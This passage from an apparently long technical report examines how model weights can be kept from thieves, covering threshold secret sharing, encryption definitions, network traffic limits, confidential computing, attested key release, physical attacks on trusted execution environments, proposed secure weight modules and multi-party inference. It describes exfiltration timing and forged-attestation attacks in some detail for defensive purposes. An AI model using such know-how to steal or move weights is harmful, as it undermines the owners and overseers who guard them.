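The loss in this method grows with n, unlike in Krawczyk's basic method, but only in proportion to n. For an attacker who computes 2^60 hashes against AES-256, the middle term is about 2^(−133) with five holders and 2^(−128) with 101. By comparison, the guessing argument for threshold decryption lost 97 bits over a similar number of modules. Bellare and Rogaway also give a variant that replaces the hash with a commitment and needs no random oracle.

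### Ramp schemes

A ramp scheme also keeps shares short, without depending on a cipher, by letting groups below the threshold learn something about the secret.

Suppose the owner uses the polynomial 11 + 3x + 5x² again, but with 11 and 3 as data and 5 as the only random number. Each share is now half as long as the data. A single share still reveals nothing, but a thief with the shares 2 and 3, from modules 1 and 2, can cancel out the random number. He learns that three times the first data number plus twice the second leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. Only 17 of the 289 possible pairs fit, so he can rule out 94% of them.

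Krawczyk objects that it is easy to measure how much information a ramp scheme leaks, but not how useful that information is. Leaked information about weights could be very useful, because a thief may be able to guess many of the numbers if the developer has fine-tuned a published model. In the example, a thief who knows that the first number is 11 can calculate that the second is 3.

The table compares the three methods for 2 TB of weights in a 3-of-5 scheme.

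| Method | Each holder stores | Total | What two holders' shares reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's scheme applied to the weights | 2 TB | 10 TB | Nothing |
| Ramp scheme with one random coefficient | 1 TB | 5 TB | Up to half of the information |
| Krawczyk's method | 0.67 TB | 3.33 TB | Nothing, if the cipher holds |

### What length does to a game-based guarantee

A game-based definition, such as SafetyPin's, limits the attacker's advantage in a game like those described earlier, in which he receives an encryption of one of two equal-length messages and tries to tell which one it is.

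SafetyPin's Theorem 10 applies to messages of any length. Its proof shows that an attacker with too few shares can't distinguish the real data key from an unrelated random one. The rest of the proof doesn't involve the modules, only an ordinary attack on the cipher by someone without the key. Message length therefore affects only the cipher's term in the security bound. The other terms, which include all the effects of adaptive corruption, are the same for a 2 TB model as for a one-line note.

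Phone backups are already gigabytes in size. Going from a 1 GB backup to 2 TB of weights makes the message 2,000 times longer but doesn't change the method.

The cipher's own guarantee weakens with length. The standard bound for AES in counter mode grows with the square of the number of 16-byte blocks encrypted under one key. It is about 2^(−77) for the 1 GB backup and about 2^(−55), or 1 in 43 quadrillion, for the 2 TB of weights. That is a loss of 22 bits, but the bound is still negligible.

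AES-GCM, the usual form of AES for storage, also can encrypt only about 64 GiB in one call, because it numbers the blocks with a 32-bit counter that would then repeat. The owner has to divide 2 TB into at least 30 pieces and must never use the same starting value twice with the same key. If two pieces shared a starting value, anyone who had both encrypted pieces could combine them to cancel out the encryption and learn how the plaintexts differ. The owner also needs protection against an attacker who reorders or drops pieces.

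*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one weight matrix) with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. A digital signature covers the file's header, which lists the tensors and the data needed to check each one. Software can load a single tensor without decrypting the rest.

The header is not encrypted, so anyone who copies the file can read the names and shapes of the tensors. These reveal much of the model's architecture, but not the weights. None of the definitions in this section requires hiding the file's length either, and the length is enough to roughly estimate the number of parameters.

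If the modules release the keys to different tensors separately, an attacker might get some of the keys, study the tensors they decrypt, and then decide which keys to target next. Jaeger and Tyagi (2020) explain in *Handling Adaptive Compromise for Practical Encryption Schemes* that the standard definition of secure encryption isn't enough to prove that the remaining messages stay secret in this situation. The game above avoids this problem because the attacker never gets a key to any part of the message. An owner can stay within the game's assumptions by protecting the whole model with one master key that the modules release or withhold as a unit.

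### Why a simulation-based guarantee fails

A simulation-based definition is stricter: it compares the real system with an imaginary one in which a simulator, a program that knows only the length of the message, has to produce everything the attacker sees. If the attacker can't tell the two apart, he can't have learned anything from the ciphertext except the length. Cryptographers like this guarantee because they can build a scheme that has it into a larger system without analysing the scheme again.

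The game-based definition doesn't let the attacker get enough shares to recover the data key, while the simulation-based definition allows him to get the key after seeing the ciphertext. If that happens, the simulator has to find a key that decrypts its fake ciphertext to the real message, which Jaeger and Tyagi call the commitment problem.

A short key makes this impossible. Suppose keys are 3 bits long and messages are 10 bits long. Whatever ciphertext the simulator chooses, the eight possible keys can decrypt it to at most eight of the 1,024 possible messages, so the simulator has no suitable key for at least 99% of the possible messages.

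In *Separating Random Oracle Proofs from Complexity Theoretic Proofs* (2002), Nielsen proved a version of this count for non-committing encryption, which lets a simulator choose the key after producing the ciphertext. Unless the simulator can also choose the outputs of a random oracle, the key can be at most two bits shorter than everything it encrypts. For 2 TB of weights, or 16 trillion bits, the data key would have to be almost as long as the weights, so the owner would have a second 2 TB secret to store.

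The theorem covers a sender who transmits any amount of data after an initial setup, with no reply from the receiver. Jaeger and Tyagi apply the same reasoning to ordinary shared-key encryption, the kind that protects a stored file.

This bound also applies to phone backups. Encryption with a 32-byte key can't meet the simulation-based definition for a 1 GB backup, or even for a 100-byte note. It can meet the definition for a message no longer than the key, so modules could exchange shares of the data key with this stronger protection. The guarantee would not extend to the weights, however carefully the modules handled the data key.

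### Two ways around the bound

With a random oracle, the simulator can succeed even when the key is short. In Nielsen's construction, the sender picks a random x, hides it with a function that only the receiver can invert, and adds the hash of x to the message. The simulator sends a random number in place of that sum. When it later learns the message, it sets the hash of x to the random number minus the message. This works as long as the attacker hasn't already asked for the hash of x, which would have required inverting the function.

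Jaeger and Tyagi used similar reasoning to show that common ways of using AES meet a simulation-based definition, if the proof treats AES or the hash function as ideal. They also examined fifteen papers on searching encrypted data and found none with a full and correct proof of this kind. Every proof that gave the details contained an error.

However, nobody can choose the outputs of a real hash function after the fact. Nielsen (2001), in *Non-Committing Encryption is Too Easy in the Random Oracle Model*, proved that the construction stops being non-committing when any real function replaces the oracle. Jaeger (2023), in *Let Attackers Program Ideal Models*, suggests that the simulation-based definition is deliberately too strong for any real scheme to meet, and that proving an idealised scheme meets it is useful as a step towards some weaker property that a real scheme could have.

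Erasing keys is the other way to avoid the bound. In a 1992 protocol by Beaver and Haber, the receiver gets a one-time pad in advance and erases the private key that protected it before the sender transmits the message. An attacker never finds the private key and the message's ciphertext together, so the simulator doesn't have to make them match. This works for a conversation but not for an archive, whose owner must keep both the ciphertext and the key as long as the file needs to be readable.

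Losing the simulation-based guarantee does limited harm to an owner of model weights, because the definition fails only when the attacker gets the data key, and by then he can read the weights anyway. Until then, the game-based guarantee still applies. If an attacker copies the encrypted file in March and takes the third module he needs in September, the owner can treat the months in between as a game in which the attacker held two modules. However, the owner can't use the encrypted weights in a larger protocol and assume that that protocol's simulation-based proof still holds.

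### How weights differ from a backup key

The theorems don't account for how valuable the secret is, how often people use it or how many copies exist. Phone backups and model weights differ in all three respects.

A backup provider guards a billion small secrets, and an attacker may not care whose backup he gets. SafetyPin's bound applies to a single backup. The simplest way to extend it to all of them is to multiply it by a billion, which raises the Diffie-Hellman term in the earlier example from 2^(−64) to about 2^(−34). A developer with one model avoids this factor. But a model that cost $78 million to train could justify a million-dollar attack, and few thieves would spend that much on one person's photographs. The developer should therefore assume a higher risk for each module than a backup provider would.

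A model in commercial service may need its data key every time a server starts, whereas a phone user recovers a backup perhaps once every few years. Suppose 1,000 servers each load the model once a week, so the modules release the key 52,000 times a year. If each release had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking the key, the yearly risk of a leak would be about 5%, more than 40 times the 0.12% chance that an attacker takes three of five modules.

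Frequent use also requires a different attack game. In SafetyPin's game, the attacker can corrupt modules but can't ask honest ones to decrypt anything. Dauterman and colleagues say that a game allowing such requests is stronger and more realistic. They believe their scheme could satisfy it but did not write out the proof.

A model may also have more legitimate copies than a backup. A developer that serves a model from 20 data centres may keep the encrypted file in all of them, and a thief can copy it from the least protected one. To change the data key, the developer must then re-encrypt all 20 files and destroy the old ones. The developer probably also has earlier checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and compressed versions of the model. Even if each has its own data key, a thief who decrypts any one of these versions has most of what he wanted.

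The last difference is that part of a model can be worth stealing. A thief who learns half the bits of a 256-bit key still has 2^128 possibilities left, which is too many to try. But developers routinely compress weights from 16 bits per number to 4 to save memory, often with only a modest loss of quality. A thief who did the same before copying the weights would need to take only 0.5 TB instead of 2 TB.

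A cipher that is secure in the game-based sense hides approximate values as well as exact ones. The danger comes from methods that leave some information exposed, such as ramp schemes. The format designed by Zhu and colleagues is another, because it lets developers save time by encrypting only some of a model's tensors. A thief would get the rest unencrypted and might be able to retrain the missing ones for much less than the cost of the whole model.

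### How much does size protect?

How long the weights take to copy depends almost entirely on the connection.

| Connection speed | 2 TB of weights | 0.5 TB compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 megabits per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief can copy the full 2 TB overnight. Data centres have much faster connections than that, so the size of the weights protects them only if outgoing traffic is also limited. Limiting speed alone isn't enough, because even at 2 megabits per second, less than many video calls use, the copying would take only about three months. The owner also has to track the total data that leaves over weeks or months, though a thief may try to evade this by spreading the copying over several accounts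 or sites. Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

The size of the weights doesn't protect the data key. But an attacker who steals the key first must still get the 2 TB encrypted file past the traffic limits, which may give the owner time to notice the theft and re-encrypt the file.

The owner is worse off if the thief copies the encrypted file first and gets the key later. Staff may guard an encrypted file less closely than a plain one because they trust the encryption. Once the thief has copied the file, the slow part of the theft is over, and the file's size gives no further protection. He can't make the copy smaller by rounding off the weights, because he can't read them, but he can take as long as he likes to copy the file, provided it doesn't change in the meantime.

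Re-encryption protects against slow copying. If the owner re-encrypts the file under a new key every month and destroys the old key, a thief who needs three months to copy the file ends up with three pieces under different keys, two of which no longer exist. It does not stop a thief who can copy the whole file within a month.

Applying Shamir's scheme to the weights themselves would leave no short key to steal. A thief would have to copy 2 TB from each of three holders, or 6 TB in all, which would take more than 13 hours at 1 gigabit per second. With Krawczyk's method, the thief would need three fragments totaling 2 TB, plus 96 bytes of key shares.

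These figures all apply to a thief who attacks the stored copies. On a machine that has already loaded the model, the traffic limit might be the only remaining defense, and the thief could compress the weights first so that he would have only a quarter as much data to send.

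## What protects the weights once the model is running?

Once a server has loaded the model, the modules that released the data key can no longer protect that copy of the weights. The copy's security then depends on the server, and increasingly on the hardware isolation that confidential computing provides. Researchers with physical access and cheap equipment broke that isolation on Intel and AMD server processors in 2025 and again in 2026.

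Two other approaches would keep the weights out of ordinary memory. One, still only a proposal, is a tamper-resistant device that runs the model itself. The other is to compute on shares of the weights without reassembling them, which works for small models but is thousands of times slower than running a model normally.

### Following one load

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about what it is and which code it runs. With current accelerators and a threshold scheme, a server would load the model like this:

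1. The server starts approved software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor feature that provides the isolation. The processor records a hash of the software, called a measurement.
2. The processor and the GPUs, which do the model's arithmetic, each sign a report. Certificates link the signatures to the manufacturers.
3. The server sends the reports to the modules, along with the encrypted data key.
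4. Each module compares the measurement with its list of approved software. If it finds a match, it applies its share and encrypts the response for that server.
5. The server combines t responses into the data key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

Attested key release ties the key to particular software as well as to credentials, so a thief with a stolen password can't load the weights into a program that copies them to disk. Each module has to check the attestation reports itself. If a single computer checked them and signaled the modules to release the key, an attacker who controlled that computer wouldn't need to corrupt any modules.

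Threshold custody would fit into the existing design of CryptoTensors, the encrypted file format described earlier. When software opens a file, it sends the file's header and its own measurements to a key service. The service checks them against access rules stored in the file, then returns the master key. Zhu and colleagues assume that this service is trustworthy and leave its protection out of scope. A service that can release the master key alone is no safer than a single module, and threshold custody would provide the missing protection.

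The format doesn't protect the weights once the model is running, because the software decrypts each tensor when it first needs it and keeps the decrypted copy in memory. In the prototype, loading a tensor of about 300 megabytes briefly took up nearly 900 megabytes of memory, because the program held one encrypted copy and two decrypted ones.

Loading the weights into GPU memory is quick. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured about 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted link to each GPU. Each GPU had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so 2 TB of weights would need at least eleven GPUs, and each could receive its part in about 18 seconds. The weights then stay in GPU memory for as long as the model runs.

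A valid report also doesn't guarantee that the key goes to the machine that produced it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection so that a client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. In attested key release the modules are the client, so if they all used the same flawed protocol, this attack would send all their responses to the wrong machine.

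### One compromise is enough again

SafetyPin also releases its secret to a machine outside the modules, but only during a brief recovery. The phone keeps the recovered data, but that data belongs only to the phone's owner. A commercial model stays decrypted for as long as people use it, and each group of GPUs serving it holds all the weights.

A thief needs only one of those groups, so the serving machines resemble the 1-of-5 scheme in which every module had a full copy of the key. Suppose each serving machine has a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, a fiftieth of the 5% assumed for a module, and all break-ins are independent. The table gives the chance that a thief gets the weights from either the modules or a serving machine.

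| Serving machines | With a 3-of-5 scheme | With a 6-of-10 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None (stored weights only) | 0.12% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.3% | 63.2% |

With a hundred serving machines, doubling the number of modules and the threshold makes almost no difference. Machines that run the same software tend to be compromised together, so the chance that a thief breaks into at least one is probably lower than the table's figure. But a single flaw could still expose the weights, whatever t and n are.

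The owner can reduce this risk by running fewer machines, running them for less time or making each one harder to break into. A retired model that runs on one machine for two days a year adds only about 0.0005% to the yearly risk, if risk is proportional to time. The modules are then the main danger again, and a larger threshold is worthwhile. A company serving the public can't do much about the number of machines or their running hours, so it has to reduce the risk per machine.

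### What current accelerators isolate

Confidential computing is the main way to lower that risk. On the servers that Asad and Grunseid tested, Intel's version, TDX, encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the host operating system never has. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to the GPUs by encrypting the data and commands the processor sends them, as well as the traffic between GPUs. An administrator with full control of the host can still shut the model down but shouldn't be able to read its weights.

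Speed is less of an objection than it used to be. Asad and Grunseid found that a well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its output when running a model, though standard software without the right settings lost 30–40%. The loss during training was 10–13%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. They measured only the loss in performance and assumed the technology was secure.

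NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of GPU. The newest system puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain, enough to hold a very large model without sending its weights across an ordinary network. NVIDIA says that Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI already use the technology to protect proprietary weights on equipment at customers' sites.

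A TEE keeps outsiders out, but it doesn't protect against bugs in the software it runs. Attestation identifies the running version but can't show that it is free of them. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced TEE deployments rely on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. Someone who controls the list of approved software can also approve a version that copies the weights out, so that list needs as much protection as the modules' shares.

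Gekker and colleagues add that the industry has no common standard for verifying attestations from different makers' hardware. This makes it harder to mix vendors. Modules that accept both Intel and AMD servers need code to check each kind of attestation, and a mistake in either check could release the key.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

Server processors have to encrypt very large memories, and chipmakers gave up some protection to do it quickly. The same data stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and the processor can't check whether the encrypted data it reads back is the latest version. Several teams have exploited these weaknesses with a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

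Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe an attack that hobbyists could carry out with less than $1,000 of equipment, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted the keys that sign attestations from an Intel machine with fully trusted status, which let them forge attestation reports for unprotected software. They also passed off another computer's GPU attestation as their own, which satisfied NVIDIA's checks while their workloads ran outside any TEE.

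For attested key release, a forged attestation report is worse than a leak from one server's memory, because honest modules would accept the report and release the data key to an unprotected machine. The attacker wouldn't have to corrupt any modules, so neither a higher threshold nor a proof of adaptive security would protect against the attack.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from listed processors in secure locations. A developer could do this easily because it knows which machines it has installed. An attacker then couldn't use signing keys extracted from a second-hand server against the developer, but the list wouldn't help if the attacker could reach a listed machine.

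*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how little physical access an attack might take. The device costs $159 in parts, and after one brief visit to install it, the attack runs entirely in software. On Intel TDX, the attack read the memory of another protected virtual machine and made a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of an approved one. Checking the processor against a list does not prevent the second result, because the false report comes from a genuine, listed machine.

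The table lists the main attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the technologies that Signal uses in SVR3.

| Attack | Disclosed | Hardware | What researchers showed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM | 2025 | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 | Physical attacks on SGX | Intel: out of scope |
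| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 with DDR5 | Stolen signing keys and forged attestations | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| TDXRay | April 2026 | Intel TDX | A malicious host can infer some data without physical access | Intel: software can prevent it |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Protected memory exposed and attestations forged on TDX | Researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing |

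Intel's notice about the first three physical attacks, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's position that its protections don't cover them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic, partly because Intel has discontinued an older consumer design that resisted this kind of attack but was slower.

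TDXRay is different because it requires control of only the host's software. The attacker watches how a protected program uses caches and other shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends writing programs so that their memory accesses don't depend on secrets. A neural network mostly reads its weights in the same order whatever their values, so this attack is probably a greater danger to users' prompts and cryptographic keys than to the weights.

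The risk from physical attacks depends on who can get near the machines. The vendors assume that a data centre provides physical security, and according to *TEE Anchor*, guarded sites do resist these attacks better. A developer that owns its buildings can therefore use TEEs to protect against remote thieves and administrators who never enter the server room. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker could still get physical access, which are through data-centre insiders, by tampering with equipment before delivery, or through legal compulsion. These correspond to the insider, supplier and state attackers described at the start. Weights on a customer's premises are even more exposed, because the customer has unrestricted physical access.

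These attacks targeted Intel and AMD processors, and none of them extracted weights from a GPU. NVIDIA's newest system uses processors that NVIDIA designed itself, and the published results don't show whether those resist similar attacks.

### A module that could run the model

An HSM protects a key well partly because the key never has to leave. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module that would do the same for weights by storing them and running the model inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Users would send in a prompt and get text back, and the module would have no command for reading the weights.

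A TEE runs on a general-purpose computer, whose operating system, drivers and other software might contain a flaw. The proposed module would have none of this software. It would hold the weights in a store that the owner can write only once, separate from the memory for prompts and results. Fixed circuits would carry weights to the arithmetic units, and an independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything other than run the model. Gekker and colleagues hope the simple design would let engineers prove some of its security properties mathematically, which is likely impractical for a commodity GPU.

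Most of this protection doesn't exist yet. HSMs contain relatively simple chips, but the weight module would need the equivalent of a full GPU inside its casing. The current US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written to address attacks by the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against such attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they consider the complete module several years away from production. They suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%.

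A frontier model with 2 TB of weights wouldn't fit in a single module with the memory of one of the GPUs that Asad and Grunseid tested. The owner would need at least eleven such modules with protected links between them, or at least three if it compressed the weights to a quarter of their size.

The model's answers would still leave the enclosure, and a thief who collected enough of them could train an imitation. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detailed output, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. But cryptographers spent decades working out which operations an HSM can safely offer, and no comparable work exists for running a model.

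The module would complement threshold custody more than replace it. Someone must still check that each module is genuine before loading the weights, and someone must hold the keys that encrypt the weights in transit. Gekker and colleagues leave open who should do these things. A company serving the public would also need many modules or groups of modules, each with a complete copy of the weights, so breaking one module or group would again be enough to steal them. Each would, however, be much harder to break than a server.

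The weight module ranked eighth in importance, but neither it nor confidential computing made the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Several authors disclosed commercial interests. Gekker, Lahav and Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and Lahav and Nevo own part of it. Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure lists recommendations these companies could profit from, on matters such as testing, auditing and agent oversight, and the weight module isn't among them. RAND also had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

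### Computing on shares of the weights

Secure multi-party computation lets several servers calculate with numbers that no single server can reconstruct. The owner splits each weight into random shares that add up to it and gives one to each server. The user's input arrives in shares too. The servers then run the model on the shares, and only the answer is reassembled.

Suppose the model has to multiply a weight of 11 by an input of 3. Two servers hold these shares, modulo 17:

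| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Input | 9 | 11 | 3 |

Adding the two numbers would be easy because each server can add its own shares without exchanging messages. The results, 13 and 1, sum to the correct total, 14.

Multiplying is harder because each server's share of the weight must also be multiplied by the other server's share of the input, which neither can do alone. If each server multiplies only its own shares, the results are 2 and 9, which add up to 11. The right answer is 33, or 16 modulo 17.

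The usual solution, which *SecureRouter* (2026) and many other systems use, is to prepare a triple in advance. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. Here a is 5, b is 8 and c is 40, or 6 modulo 17. The servers hold shares of all three but don't know the numbers themselves:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| c | 10 | 13 | 6 |

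1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight, and its share of b from its share of the input.
2. The servers exchange these results and add them up. Both now know that the weight minus a is 6 and the input minus b is 12.
3. Each server adds its share of c, 6 times its share of b and 12 times its share of a. Server 1 also adds 6 × 12.
4. Server 1 has 10 + 6 + 24 + 72 = 112, or 10. Server 2 has 13 + 42 + 36 = 91, or 6. These are shares of 16, the correct product.

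No one can learn the weight or the input from the exchanged numbers alone, because a and b are random. But anyone who knew that a was 5 and saw the 6 could work out the weight without either server's share. Whoever prepares the triples could therefore become a single point of failure. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) assumes a trusted dealer for this step and requires fresh random numbers for each hidden value, since hiding two values with the same number would reveal the difference between them.

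Real systems multiply whole matrices this way, which saves many messages. A language model also contains functions that require comparing hidden numbers, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities. These functions take little time in ordinary use. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) explains that they account for most of the overhead in multi-party computation, because the servers must exchange messages repeatedly for each one.

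### How slow and how small

PUMA, a system that divides the computation among three servers, takes about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of AI services. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. An ordinary GPU can produce dozens of tokens a second with a model of that size, and at 50 a second it would finish the same answer in six seconds.

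Newer systems are faster, but not by enough to close this gap. Ma and colleagues report a system that runs language models 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best previous system of its kind, with 9–16% less traffic while the model runs. Progress is hard to measure because the tests differ so much. Das, Azad and Saxena examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable.

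They also found that the largest model anyone had run under standard cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, and that the record had stopped rising. A model with a trillion parameters is 77 times as large. They project that a model with about 70 billion parameters would take minutes to hours per token, with gigabytes of traffic while it runs and terabytes more to set it up.

That traffic conflicts with the limit on connection speed described earlier. At 10 megabits per second, each gigabyte would take 13 minutes. The owner would have to allow fast connections between the servers, and a thief who controlled one server could try to use those connections to reach the shares on the others.

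Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, avoids most of the messages but needs far more computation. Zhu and colleagues cite a system that took several minutes for one pass through a model of about 100 million parameters.

### Which attackers the shares stop

Much of this research protects the user's prompt rather than the model. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise, although their method also works with secret-shared weights. In many two-party systems, the provider keeps the weights in plaintext and hides them only from the customer, which doesn't protect them from a thief inside the provider. Custody requires a system that splits the weights among the servers, and Das, Azad and Saxena note that multiplying by split weights takes more resources.

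Ma and colleagues allow the attacker to corrupt one of two servers. Their guarantee and PUMA's both cover only a semi-honest attacker, who reads everything on a corrupted server but lets it keep following the protocol. Neither guarantee covers an intruder who alters the software.

The field usually classifies attackers by whether they follow the protocol, and less often by whether they choose which servers to corrupt in advance (static) or during the run (adaptive). With so few servers, the difference between static and adaptive attackers matters little. If security is defined as a game about the secrecy of the weights, a proof against static attackers can be extended to adaptive ones by guessing which server the attacker will corrupt. If the attacker can corrupt only one, this loses one bit of security with two servers and under two bits with three. A bigger problem is that an attacker can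 corrupt the servers one after another over time, unless the owner keeps renewing terabytes of shares.

Stronger security guarantees make inference slower. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) protects against servers that break the protocol. Running BERT-Base, a language model with only about 110 million parameters, took 89.7 seconds over a simulated long-distance network, including 39 seconds of checking for cheating. Inference can also use more servers; *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests neural networks split among 11 to 63 parties.

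A developer with a retired model might tolerate very slow answers to rare, important questions. At an hour per token, a model of 70 billion parameters would need about four days to generate 100 tokens. None of the 62 systems in the survey has run a model even that large.
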